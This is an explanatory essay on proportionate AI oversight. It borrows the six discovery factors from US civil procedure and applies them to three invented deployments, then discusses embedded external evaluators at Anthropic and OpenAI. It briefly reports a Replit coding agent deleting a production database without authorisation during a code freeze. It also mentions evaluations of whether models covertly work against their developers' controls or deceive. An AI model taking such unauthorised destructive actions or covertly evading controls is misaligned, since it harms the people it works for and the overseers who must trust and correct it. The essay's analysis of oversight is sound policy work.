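# How Much Oversight an AI Deployment Should Have to Bear: Proportionality, Stakes, Autonomy, Reversibility and Rare Catastrophes

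## The question, and three deployments to test answers on

AI oversight is the work people do to catch and correct the failures of AI systems. It includes testing a system before it goes into use, monitoring it while it runs, and having a person check what it produces. Laws and official guides in many countries now require some of this work in proportion to the risk, but very few specify how much.

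The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. It sorts AI systems into levels of risk and puts its main duties on the high-risk ones. For those, the European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires human oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but it does not set a number of reviewers, hours or checks. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that an amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems.

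The rule on risk management has the same gap. In the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the risk that remains after all safeguards must be "judged to be acceptable", and testing must use "probabilistic thresholds" that the Act leaves others to choose. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires "appropriate resources" for the people who manage risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these resources as staff, money, information and computing, but gives no amounts. Outside Europe, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* covers systems that take actions as well as write text. It has departments plan "how much oversight will be required" and leaves the amount to them.

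These rules do at least rank deployments by how much oversight they need. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads Article 14 as demanding more for a system that triages emergency patients, perhaps a person who can step in immediately, than for one that screens CVs, where periodic audits and an override might be enough. But somebody still has to decide how much oversight each one gets, such as how often to audit the CV screener and how many people should stand by in the emergency room.

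Other industries state acceptable risk as a number. In aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion working hours. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, compared that standard with AI rules in the EU, the United States and China and found no major framework that states acceptable risk in measurable terms. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, studied an early draft of the Act that required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". They argued that such a vague duty would encourage companies to stop wherever they liked, without a principled reason.

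American courts have worked out an answer to a similar question in limiting how much a party must spend on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant information.

### What oversight consists of, and what it costs

A deployment is one AI system in one use. The same model can answer homework questions in one deployment and run a warehouse in another, and the warehouse may need far more oversight. The provider develops the system or model and supplies it, and the deployer puts it to use. A company that builds a system for its own staff is both. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* makes the same distinction and does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. So when someone chats with a public model at home, any duty of oversight falls on the provider.

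Oversight effort is the testing, monitoring and human review that a deployment must undergo, measured in money, staff time, computing and delay. Testing means running trials to find failures before a system is released or changed. Monitoring means that software or people watch a system in use to notice failures as they happen or afterwards. Human review means that a person checks an output or approves an action before it takes effect.

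Writers on the subject often talk about loops instead. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, which is human review. A human "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at overall results; both are monitoring. Looking only at overall results works at any scale, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who do this see harm to individuals late. Human review can fail too. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) draws attention to the employee who rubber-stamps whatever the machine produces, and so formally takes part in every decision without overseeing any of them.

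The burden of a measure includes all its downsides. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) separates the resources a test uses (the work of designing it, and the computing, time and people needed to run it) from its intrusiveness, such as requiring access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupting a service. The burden also includes lost privacy, since monitoring a chatbot can mean reading people's conversations, and any benefits of the AI that the measure prevents. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners use AI agents, one participant said that following an agent too closely can defeat the purpose of having it and turns the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

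The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Residual risk is the risk left after all required measures are in place. A proportionality test requires a measure only if its likely benefit justifies its burden, so every such test accepts some residual risk.

Four more terms describe what can go wrong:

- Stakes are how severe the possible harm is and how many people it could reach.
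- Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding each step.
- Reversibility is whether, how fast and at what cost people can undo the effects of an action.
- A tail risk is a very unlikely outcome whose harm is large enough to matter to the total risk.

### Harm from too little oversight, and from too much

A British case shows what happens when an organisation drops a check. HMRC, the UK tax authority, matched its Child Benefit records against airline data to find claimants who had left the country. The matching involved no AI, but many offices now want to automate this kind of process further. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, a pilot in 2024 went well. For the first full rollout, in August 2025, HMRC removed an early check against payroll tax records. By October it had suspended payments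 on 23,794 claims, and by April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of them as eligible. Nobody had made a formal risk assessment. The rollout also saved £60 million, so scrapping the data matching would have been costly too. The claimants needed the payroll check, and HMRC restored it within weeks.

The US Social Security Administration faces the opposite danger. Federal law requires it to review most disability beneficiaries at least every three years, and many of those reviews would change nothing. The agency's *Processing Center Instructions for Continuing Disability Review Mailer Forms* (2026) describes how it avoids some of them. The agency uses a statistical profile to identify people whose condition is unlikely to have improved, and sends them a short form. It puts off the full medical review unless their answers point to a change. A deferral costs about $50, while a full review costs $750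 to $800. The manual also notes that an unnecessary review may cause anxiety, even for someone who keeps their benefits. As a safeguard, the agency sends about 5% of the returned forms to full review regardless of the answers.

The drawbacks of too much oversight are even easier to see with AI agents. People buy an agent so that they don't have to do each step themselves, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can undercut that benefit. When tasks are long enough, people can't approve every step, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, concede that there is no method yet for determining when requiring a test is proportionate, and that without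 one the rules may protect people too little or burden companies too much.

### Three deployments

The following three deployments are fictional, and every figure that describes them is invented.

Deployment A is a benefits office's model that closes 300,000 claim reviews a year because it predicts they will change nothing. A wrong closure costs a claimant about $400, and an appeal can correct it. The Social Security system is similar, except that when it wrongly defers a review, the benefits continue and the government pays for the error. In deployment A the claimant pays, and has to notice the error to appeal. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists certain uses of AI in access to essential public services as high-risk, so a European office with such a model could well fall under the Act's heavier duties.

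Deployment B is a coding agent that has write access to a company's live systems and takes 2,000 actions a day. Each year there is a 1% chance that it causes a $5 million loss, and some of its actions are irreversible. Accidents of this kind have already happened. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite the coding agent of the software company Replit, which deleted a production database without authorisation during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. They conclude that checks have to come before irreversible actions. But checking all 2,000 actions, at one minute each, would take more than 33 hours of human review a day.

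Deployment C is a general-purpose model open to the public. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it contributes to a $100 billion disaster. One such disaster might begin as in Mougan and colleagues' case study, where a malicious person uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely available software. C's provider does not know who most of its users are, and most requests are harmless.

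### Expected loss, and what an average hides

The simplest way to combine a probability and a severity into one number is to multiply them. The result is the expected loss, which is the average loss per year over a very long period.

| Deployment (all figures invented) | Harm | Chance | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: benefits office's model | $400 per wrong closure | Unknown until someone measures the error rate | $1.2 million for each percentage point of wrong closures |
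| B: coding agent | $5 million | 1% a year | 0.01 × $5 million = $50,000 |
| C: public general-purpose model | $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.0001 × $100 billion = $10 million |

The figure for A is 1% of 300,000 closures, or 3,000 claimants, at $400 each. The figure for C is high in one respect, because it attributes the whole disaster to a model that would be only one of its causes.

Expected loss gives a rough first limit on oversight effort. If averages were all that mattered, the company in B should pay at most $50,000 a year, even for a measure that removed the entire risk. Across 730,000 actions, that is about seven cents each, which buys little of a reviewer's time. The provider of C could justify spending 200 times as much in total.

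But averages are not all that matters. For a start, very different situations can produce the same average. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) offers a useful way to take the number apart:

expected harm = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average severity of the harm

The middle term depends on how automated the system is, and it is the term that monitoring and human review mainly affect. Testing mainly lowers the chance of a failure, by finding faults that engineers can fix before release. The 1% in deployment B could describe an agent with a 2% yearly chance of a dangerous error that goes uncaught half the time, or an agent with a 50% yearly chance of such an error and reviewers who miss one in fifty. Both have an expected loss of $50,000. But the company with the second agent relies almost entirely on its reviewers. If they get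 tired and start to miss one error in five, its expected loss rises tenfold.

The average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. A retailer whose AI system makes small billing errors totaling $10 million every year has the same expected loss as deployment C. The retailer can budget for the errors, see from year to year whether its safeguards reduce them, and refund its customers. The provider of C can do none of this, because in almost every year it loses nothing, and in the exceptional year the damage is 10,000 times the average and falls largely on people who had no say in the deployment.

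The sum leaves out some harms. The $400 in deployment A does not include the stress of losing income without warning, which some of HMRC's claimants reported. Teichmann makes a related point about rights. The AI Act treats discrimination and loss of privacy as risks but sets no numeric threshold for how much of either is acceptable, so there is no agreed severity to multiply by.

The probability may also be wrong in ways that experience will not reveal for a very long time. If the yearly chance of disaster in C is 1 in 10,000, the provider has a 99.9% chance of getting through a decade without one. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, the provider still has a 99% chance of doing so, but the expected loss is $100 million a year instead of $10 million.

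## How American courts limit the cost of discovery

During discovery, each side in an American lawsuit can send the other written questions, demand documents and e-mails, and question witnesses under oath. This matters most to people who sue an organisation. An employee who believes her employer fired her for complaining about discrimination usually has little beyond her own papers, while her managers' messages about her are on the company's computers.

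The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Proportionality in Electronic Discovery* (2017), a guide by lawyers and judges, explains that federal courts assume whoever receives a request for information will pay to answer it. An extra request therefore costs the requester very little but can cost the responder a great deal. In *McPeek v. Ashcroft*, a ruling about old backup tapes, Facciola (2001) pointed out that a company that would have to spend $300,000 on restoring tapes will settle a $100,000 lawsuit to avoid the expense. Responders can also abuse the process by withholding documents and pleading that a search would cost too much.

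So judges need a way to decide, before anyone knows what a search will find, how much searching is enough. Someone deciding how thoroughly to test an AI system faces a similar problem.

### The six factors

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(1), a party can obtain information if it is relevant to a claim or defence, is not privileged (as confidential advice from a lawyer is), and is "proportional to the needs of the case". The rule gives six factors for judging proportionality:

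1. The importance of the issues at stake. A lawsuit over free speech or discrimination can matter to many people besides the two parties.
2. The amount in controversy, which is the money the parties are fighting over.
3. The parties' relative access to relevant information. If one side holds nearly all the evidence, it can expect to do most of the searching.
4. The parties' resources. These include staff, technology and even health as well as money. In one case from 2007, a court refused to let a party question a witness who knew little about the dispute and was caring for a spouse with a life-threatening illness.
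5. The importance of the discovery in resolving the issues. A second copy of an e-mail that both sides already have resolves nothing.
6. Whether the burden or expense of the discovery outweighs its likely benefit.

The sixth factor is whether the burden or expense of the discovery outweighs its likely benefit, and the other five mostly help a judge estimate both. The rule doesn't assign weights to the factors. The Sedona Conference warns that proportionality can't be reduced to a simple quantitative formula, so two reasonable judges could disagree about the same request.

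### How the rule came to look like this

Laporte and Redgrave (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Achieving Proportionality*, trace the rule's history. By the mid-1970s, lawyers had learned to use the broad federal rules to make discovery slow and expensive for their opponents. In 1983 the advisory committee that drafts the rules deleted a sentence that had let parties use discovery as often as they liked. It instead told judges to limit discovery that was too expensive or burdensome given the needs of the case, the amount in dispute, the parties' resources and the importance of the issues. It also required lawyers to certify, by signing, that each request or objection was reasonable, and those who violated this requirement risked sanctions.

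The committee added two more considerations in 1993: whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit, and how much the discovery would help to resolve the case. But lawyers and judges made little use of the provision. Laporte and Redgrave searched a large legal database and found only 120 federal cases between 1993 and 2006 that cited it. Meanwhile, e-mail had multiplied the number of documents that a party might have to search. In 2006 the committee responded with a special rule for electronic sources that are hard to reach. A party doesn't have to search these sources if it shows that it could do so only at undue cost, unless the requester gives a good reason.

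The current version began in 2013, when the committee proposed moving the proportionality factors from a separate list of limits into the definition of what parties may ask for. The proposal drew more than 2,300 written comments. Defendants' lawyers mostly supported it and plaintiffs' lawyers mostly opposed it, partly because the amount in controversy came first in the list. An association of employment lawyers in Tennessee cited a worker who had suffered egregious racial harassment but whose claim was worth only $6,000, and who would get hardly any discovery if judges looked mainly at the money. In response, the committee put the importance of the issues first and added the factor on relative access to information. The amended rule took effect on 1 December 2015.

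In its note to the rule, the committee repeated a 1983 warning that some cases matter "far beyond the monetary amount involved". Courts had already acted on this idea. In a 1968 case that The Sedona Conference cites, a federal appeals court accepted that an employee's claim for back pay might be tiny but still thought it justified a full inquiry into the company's employment practices.

The note also covers what each side has to show. Shira Scheindlin, a federal judge in New York, had objected that the new wording might force requesters to prove that their requests were proportional. The committee replied that it would not, and that each side should contribute what it knows. The responder usually has the best, and often the only, information about cost, while the requester should explain how the material bears on the case.

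Judges expect the responder to support its claims of burden with real figures. If a company complains that a search would turn up too many documents, it should run the search and report the number. In a 2014 case, a maker of medical products wanted the plaintiffs to share its discovery costs and cited an unnamed vendor's estimate of $500,000. The judge refused because the estimate didn't show which costs were unusual enough to share. Judges also give little weight to burdens that responders created themselves. In 2015 a court rejected a hospital company's complaint about the cost of retrieving e-mails because the company had chosen to preserve them on tapes meant for disaster recovery.

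### Testing a sample first

*McPeek v. Ashcroft* shows what judges can do when nobody knows whether a search is worth its cost. Steven McPeek, a US Department of Justice employee, had accused a senior official of sexual harassment and later sued, claiming that colleagues had retaliated against him. The department searched its current files but refused to search its backup tapes. It had made the tapes for crash recovery, so each one held a snapshot of a server on a particular day, in no useful order. Restoring the e-mail from one tape would take eight hours at $93 or more an hour, so each tape would cost at least $744 before anyone read a message.

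Judge Facciola preferred a sliding scale: the more likely a tape is to contain relevant information, the fairer it is to make the department search it at its own expense. He rejected a rule that the department always pays, because McPeek's lawyers would then have no reason to ask for anything less than all the tapes. He also rejected making McPeek pay every time, since McPeek would have got the same search for free had the records been on paper.

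To find out how likely that was, Facciola ordered a test run. The department had to restore one supervisor's e-mail for one year, starting the day before McPeek's lawyer wrote a letter complaining of retaliation. It then had to report under oath what it found and how much time and money it spent. The two sides disagreed about how well the search had gone. In 2003 the court decided that further searches were mostly unjustified, according to *Court Determines that Additional Searches Are Largely Unwarranted*, a summary of the follow-up ruling.

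### One request, worked through the six factors

A judge can also shift some or all of the cost to the requester. Scheindlin had to decide whether to do this in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* in May 2003. Laura Zubulake, a senior salesperson at the investment bank UBS, had filed a charge of sex discrimination, and the bank fired her less than two months later. She sued and asked for all communications about her between UBS employees. The two sides narrowed this to the e-mails of five people over a little more than two years. Many of those e-mails existed only on 94 backup tapes, which UBS said would cost $175,000 to restore, not counting lawyers' time to read the e-mails.

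The judge applied an earlier wording of the rule, but the facts fit today's six factors well. The issues are important because the case concerns discrimination and retaliation. The amount in controversy is large, since Zubulake estimated her damages at up to $13 million, and $175,000 is about 1.3% of that. UBS has nearly all the access to the information and far more resources than an employee who has lost her job.

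The fifth factor is harder to judge. UBS had handed over about 100 pages of e-mails and insisted that this was everything, but Zubulake had about 450 pages, so UBS's production was clearly incomplete. One e-mail that had already surfaced suggested firing her "ASAP" after she filed her charge. The tapes could well contain more like it, or they could contain hundreds of copies of routine messages.

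The sixth factor, whether the burden of a search outweighs its benefit, depends on where the e-mails are. UBS also kept some of them on optical disks, which its staff could easily search for Zubulake's name, so the benefit of searching the disks plainly outweighed the burden. But the disks held only messages to and from people outside the bank. Her managers' messages to each other were on the tapes, each of which took about five days to restore.

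Scheindlin ordered UBS to produce the e-mails from all the optical disks and servers, and from selected backup tapes. The contents of those tapes would help determine who should pay to restore the rest. UBS estimated that each tape would cost about $1,860 to restore, so a sample of five would cost around $9,300, a small sum to spend before deciding whether to spend $175,000. In *Hagemeyer N. Am., Inc. v. Gateway Data Sci. Corp.* (2004), a Wisconsin court ordered a sample of five tapes and let the plaintiff choose them.

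If Zubulake had stood to win only $200,000, restoring all the tapes would have cost $175,000, almost nine-tenths of her claim, and a judge would have needed strong reasons to order it at UBS's expense. Shifting the cost to her might not have helped her much either, because few people who have just lost their job can pay that much to look for evidence. The 2015 amendment explicitly allows judges to divide discovery costs between the parties, but the committee added that this should not become common practice.

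### Documents that nobody has seen

A serious objection from plaintiffs' lawyers is that a plaintiff has to explain why documents matter without having read them, while the party that can read them has a strong incentive to call them worthless. The Sedona Conference concedes that it may be hard to evaluate information until someone produces it. In a 2014 case that Laporte and Redgrave describe, investors suspected that a company had failed to hand over relevant e-mails, and they asked for records of its earlier searches to check. The judge refused because they had no factual basis for the suspicion. The investors came back with 18 e-mails, obtained from other people, that the company had not produced. The judge refused again because the earlier searches would have caught at most three of them.

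The usual reply is that plaintiffs don't have to prove what the documents contain. They can point to who wrote them and when, or to gaps in the other side's production, as Zubulake could with her 450 pages. If real doubt remains, the judge can order a sample. The factor on relative access also helps plaintiffs, since it favours a party with little information of its own.

Sampling works well when useful documents are fairly common, but much less well when everything depends on a single one. Suppose that one decisive e-mail sits on one of 94 tapes. A random sample of five tapes has only about a 5% chance of including it, and if the sample turns up nothing, searching the other 89 will look like a waste of money. Choosing the sample carefully improves the odds, which is a good reason to let the plaintiff pick the tapes or to start from the date of a complaint, as Facciola did, but this requires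 someone to know roughly where to look.

The Sedona Conference advises more caution about deleting information than about declining to search it, because a mistake in preserving documents may lose the evidence for good. If the documents still exist, a search that was too narrow can be repeated, and other mistakes in producing them can usually be corrected.

### Utah's fixed limits

Weighing six factors takes time and invites argument. Scheindlin, who opposed the 2015 amendment, predicted that the party requesting discovery would say a case was worth a million dollars and the other party would say ten thousand. Since November 2011, Utah's courts have avoided much of this argument by sorting cases into three tiers, mainly by the amount the plaintiff claims, each with a fixed allowance of discovery. Utah had modelled its earlier rules on the federal ones, but its advisory committee concluded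 that those rules suited big, complex cases and had made the state's courts too expensive for many people.

| Utah's limits for each side | Tier 1: $50,000 or less | Tier 2: between $50,000 and $300,000, or non-monetary claims | Tier 3: $300,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Requests for documents | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Requests to admit a fact | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Hours of questioning ordinary witnesses | 3 | 15 | 30 |
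| Days to finish discovery of facts | 120 | 180 | 210 |

Even without a request, both sides must also disclose the evidence they plan to use. A party that wants more discovery than its allowance must get the other side's agreement or ask the judge. It must also certify that it has approved a budget and that the extra discovery is proportional. In Utah the requester has to show that a request is proportional, a burden the federal committee declined to impose.

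The National Center for State Courts, a research organisation, evaluated the reform in 2015 by comparing cases from before and after it, surveying lawyers and holding focus groups with judges. Cases of all types and tiers tended to finish sooner. Outside debt collection and family law, the share of cases that settled rose by 13 to 18 percentage points. Parties rarely went to court for more discovery. They filed agreements to exceed the limits in 0.9% of cases and made contested requests in 0.4%.

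The tiers may not account for all of this improvement. Settlements also rose in cases where the defendant never responded to the lawsuit, even though no discovery would be expected in those cases. The National Center for State Courts calls this an unexpected "shadow effect" of the reform, but something else in Utah could equally have increased settlements. One judicial district also introduced a fast procedure for discovery disputes at the same time as the tiers, and the rest of the state followed by 2013, so it is hard to tell which change reduced the number of disputes.

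Lawyers also found ways around the limits. After the reform, fewer cases were in Tier 1 even though the share of judgments under $50,000 rose, so some plaintiffs were probably inflating their claims to get more discovery. Judges suspected that lawyers often agreed on extra discovery without telling the court. Lawyers reported finishing fact discovery on time in only 38% of Tier 1 cases, 25% of Tier 2 cases and no Tier 3 cases.

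A fixed limit can also be too strict for a small claim that raises an important issue. In Utah, the Tennessee worker's $6,000 harassment claim would fall into Tier 1, which allows no written questions and three hours of witness testimony, unless the worker also sought something other than money. Under the federal rule, a judge could decide that the issue was important enough to justify more discovery.

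### What discovery costs in practice

The best figures on cost come from before the 2015 amendment. In *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*, Lee and Willging (2009) of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, asked lawyers about federal civil cases that had closed in late 2008. About 47% of the lawyers they invited took part. The researchers measured the stakes of a case as the gap between the best and worst outcomes the client could reasonably expect.

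| Lawyers' answers, in cases with some discovery | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Defendants' lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Own side's discovery cost as a share of the stakes, median | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| The same share at the 95th percentile | 25% | 30.5% |
| Discovery cost too much for the stakes | 23% | 27.2% |
| Discovery cost the right amount | 58.8% | 56.8% |
| Discovery cost too little | 16% | 18% |
| Discovery produced too little information | 36% | 22.4% |

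In a typical case, discovery was cheap compared with what the parties stood to win or lose, and only in a small minority of cases did its cost come near a third of the stakes. Plaintiffs' lawyers were more likely to complain of too little information than of too much cost. Discovery costs also seem to force settlements less often than people fear. More than a quarter of lawyers said the cost had made a settlement more likely, but fewer than 3% said the case would not have settled without that cost.

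The survey doesn't clearly show where discovery costs become excessive. Defendants' lawyers who thought the cost was about right had spent a median of 2.5% of the stakes. Those who thought it excessive had medians of only 5.7% to 10.9%, depending on how strongly they felt. Costs also took a larger share of the stakes when clients cared mainly about something other than money, such as a precedent or their reputation. The median for defendants was 4.8% in those cases, compared with 3% where such concerns mattered little.

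These figures are all the lawyers' own estimates, and more than half of the lawyers invited did not respond. The survey also can't show whether the parties found the evidence that mattered, because lawyers can't count documents that were never found.

There is less evidence on what the 2015 amendment changed. Klonoff (2018), in *Application of the New “Proportionality” Discovery Rule in Class Actions*, read all of the roughly 135 published opinions that applied the new rule to a class action between December 2015 and April 2018. Klonoff found that the amendment had made little difference to class actions, though some lawyers had expected it to hit them especially hard. Klonoff describes the study as anecdotal rather than empirical, and published opinions leave out requests that lawyers trimmed or dropped before they reached a judge. Still, the result matches what John Koeltl, a federal judge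 who helped to organise the reform, suggested at a public hearing in 2014. Koeltl saw no reason why judges would start to read the factors differently, since they had been weighing nearly the same ones for 30 years.

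## Applying the six discovery factors to AI oversight

The six factors that judges weigh in discovery can also help to decide how much oversight an AI deployment needs. Rule 26 governs lawsuits and has no force over AI, so this is an argument by analogy. Each factor becomes a question:

| Factor in discovery | Question about AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Importance of the issues | Whose rights or lives could the system affect? |
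| Amount in controversy | How large a loss could it cause, and how likely is that loss? |
| Relative access to information | What do the provider and deployer know that outsiders can't find out? |
| Parties' resources | What money, staff and computing does the firm have? |
| Importance of the discovery | Could the result of a test change whether or how the firm deploys the system? |
| Burden against benefit | Does the measure cost more than it is likely to achieve? |

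Judges apply the factors to a specific request, so applying them to deployment B requires a specific proposal. Suppose an engineer proposes testing the company's coding agent for two weeks on a copy of the live systems before giving it write access to the real ones. The trial would cost $15,000 in staff time, computing and delay. These figures, like all the others for deployment B, are invented.

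### The factors applied to a coding agent

The importance of the issues depends on what the company in B does. If it runs an online shop, it would miss orders and annoy its customers if its database were deleted, and this factor would add little. If it manages a hospital's prescription records, the same mistake could kill a patient. The hospital should hold the trial even if the financial case for it is weak.

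The second factor, the amount in controversy, needs to be adjusted for probability. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *Guidelines and Best Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments Concerning Proportionality*, a guide from Duke Law School, explains that this amount is usually what the plaintiff claims or could claim in good faith. It includes no discount for the chance of losing. The expected loss of $50,000 a year is a better comparison for the trial, which costs 30% of that. The trial costs only 0.3% of the full $5 million loss, but that percentage would be the same if the chance of the accident were one in a million, when the trial would be a waste of money.

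Access to information is split between the provider and the deployer. If the company bought the agent, the provider knows how the agent failed in earlier tests, and the company knows which of its databases have working backups. The customers whose records are at risk know neither. So the provider should hand over its test results, and the company should run the trial.

The company's resources include its engineers and equipment as well as its money. A firm with two engineers might be unable to build a realistic copy of its systems. But unlike a defendant, who doesn't choose to be sued, the firm chooses whether to deploy an agent. It can give the agent read-only access to its data until it has the resources to test the agent on such a copy.

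The fifth factor, how much a test could change the decision, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the agent saves the company $150,000 a year, and the 1% chance of an accident is an average of two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that the agent is fairly safe, with a 0.5% yearly chance of the $5 million loss. There is a 10% chance that it has a serious fault, which raises the yearly chance to 5.5%. The faulty agent's expected loss is $275,000 a year, which is $125,000 more than it saves.

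If the trial would certainly reveal the fault, and the company would then cancel the deployment, the trial has a 10% chance of saving $125,000 in the first year. That makes it worth $12,500, slightly less than it costs. The trial is worth more if engineers could repair the fault for $25,000 and make the agent as safe as the good one. After the repair and an expected loss of $25,000, the company would gain $100,000 instead of losing $125,000. A 10% chance of that $225,000 improvement is worth $22,500, which is more than the trial costs. The trial is worth nothing if the managers will launch on Monday whatever it shows.

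Tests of advanced models can also come too late to be useful. Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Repeating a test also adds little. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, doesn't require providers to duplicate earlier assessments that still fit the risk.

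The sixth factor, burden against benefit, can be settled in stages. The Bolch Judicial Institute suggests that judges grant part of a doubtful request and decide on the rest later. The company in B could do the same by first spending $4,000 on a few days of testing only the commands that delete data, then deciding whether to test more.

### Who gets to look inside AI companies

The gap in access is widest for general-purpose models like the one in deployment C. Anyone can query a released model, but outsiders can't normally see how the company trained it, what its own tests found or what worries its staff. In autumn 2026, two leading developers gave some outsiders more access.

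In October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave office space and company equipment to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company lets evaluators see it and publish their conclusions.

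METR had been working at Anthropic since August on a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews, and that Anthropic did not pay METR. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

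The access still made a difference. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and checked it against internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version had much less information to check that judgement against.

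OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models covertly work against their developers' controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

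Apollo Research and Transluce face different limits on what they can publish. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

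OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and critics think the company has fallen well short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks those conversations matter because employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that OpenAI has not yet met its promise.

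A month before Anthropic's arrangement was announced, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. METR acknowledges the social ties. The other two complaints are serious for anyone who hopes that evaluators will act as regulators, but less so if their job is to find out things the public would otherwise not know, such as the July threshold.

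Under the EU's code, the evaluators with the most access also face the heaviest limits on what they can publish. After a model's release, the provider must give outside evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, but doesn't have to let them into its offices. The provider can delay publication of their findings for up to 30 business days, or longer if exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

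### Lighter duties for small firms

The EU's code also takes account of a firm's resources. Before releasing a model, a provider must send a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. Small and medium-sized firms can include less detail if their size requires it, and they can ask the AI Office for support in arranging outside evaluation. The code allows exemptions from some reporting duties. But small firms still have to assess the risks of their models, and they can't release a model unless they have found its risks acceptable.

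A small firm's model can do as much harm as a large one's. If the provider of deployment C had 50 employees instead of 5,000, the invented chance of a $100 billion disaster would still be 1 in 10,000 a year. This is a good reason not to let small firms leave a greater residual risk, and the code is mostly consistent with it, since it relaxes the paperwork for small firms but keeps the assessment.

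Even letting small firms file shorter reports carries some risk, because the AI Office relies on these reports. When a short report omits the details of a test, officials can't easily tell whether the firm was saving time or hiding a poor test. Small firms could safely leave out some background on how they expect customers to use the model, but they should report their evidence on dangerous capabilities in full.

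The best argument for giving small firms some relief is that much of the cost of testing doesn't shrink with the firm. The code suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most kinds of evaluation. A large company can assign people to that work without much disruption, but a startup might have to stop developing its product. If the duties drive small firms out, the largest companies will face less competition, and the public won't necessarily be any safer. Help from the AI Office and shared testing tools, which the code encourages, reduce the cost without lowering the standard.

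Another solution is to base relief on the model instead of the firm. The code already waives outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has been through the full process. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, and the provider must know of no differences that would materially increase the risk. This works well for a company that releases a slightly changed version of its own model. It rarely helps a startup with its first model, because the startup would have to use another company's model for comparison. To do that, it needs enough information to assess that model fully, including its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

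Relief for small firms may soon matter more. The experts who led drafting of this part of the code assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the group this part covers if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and these experts cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold.

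### Where the comparison with a lawsuit breaks down

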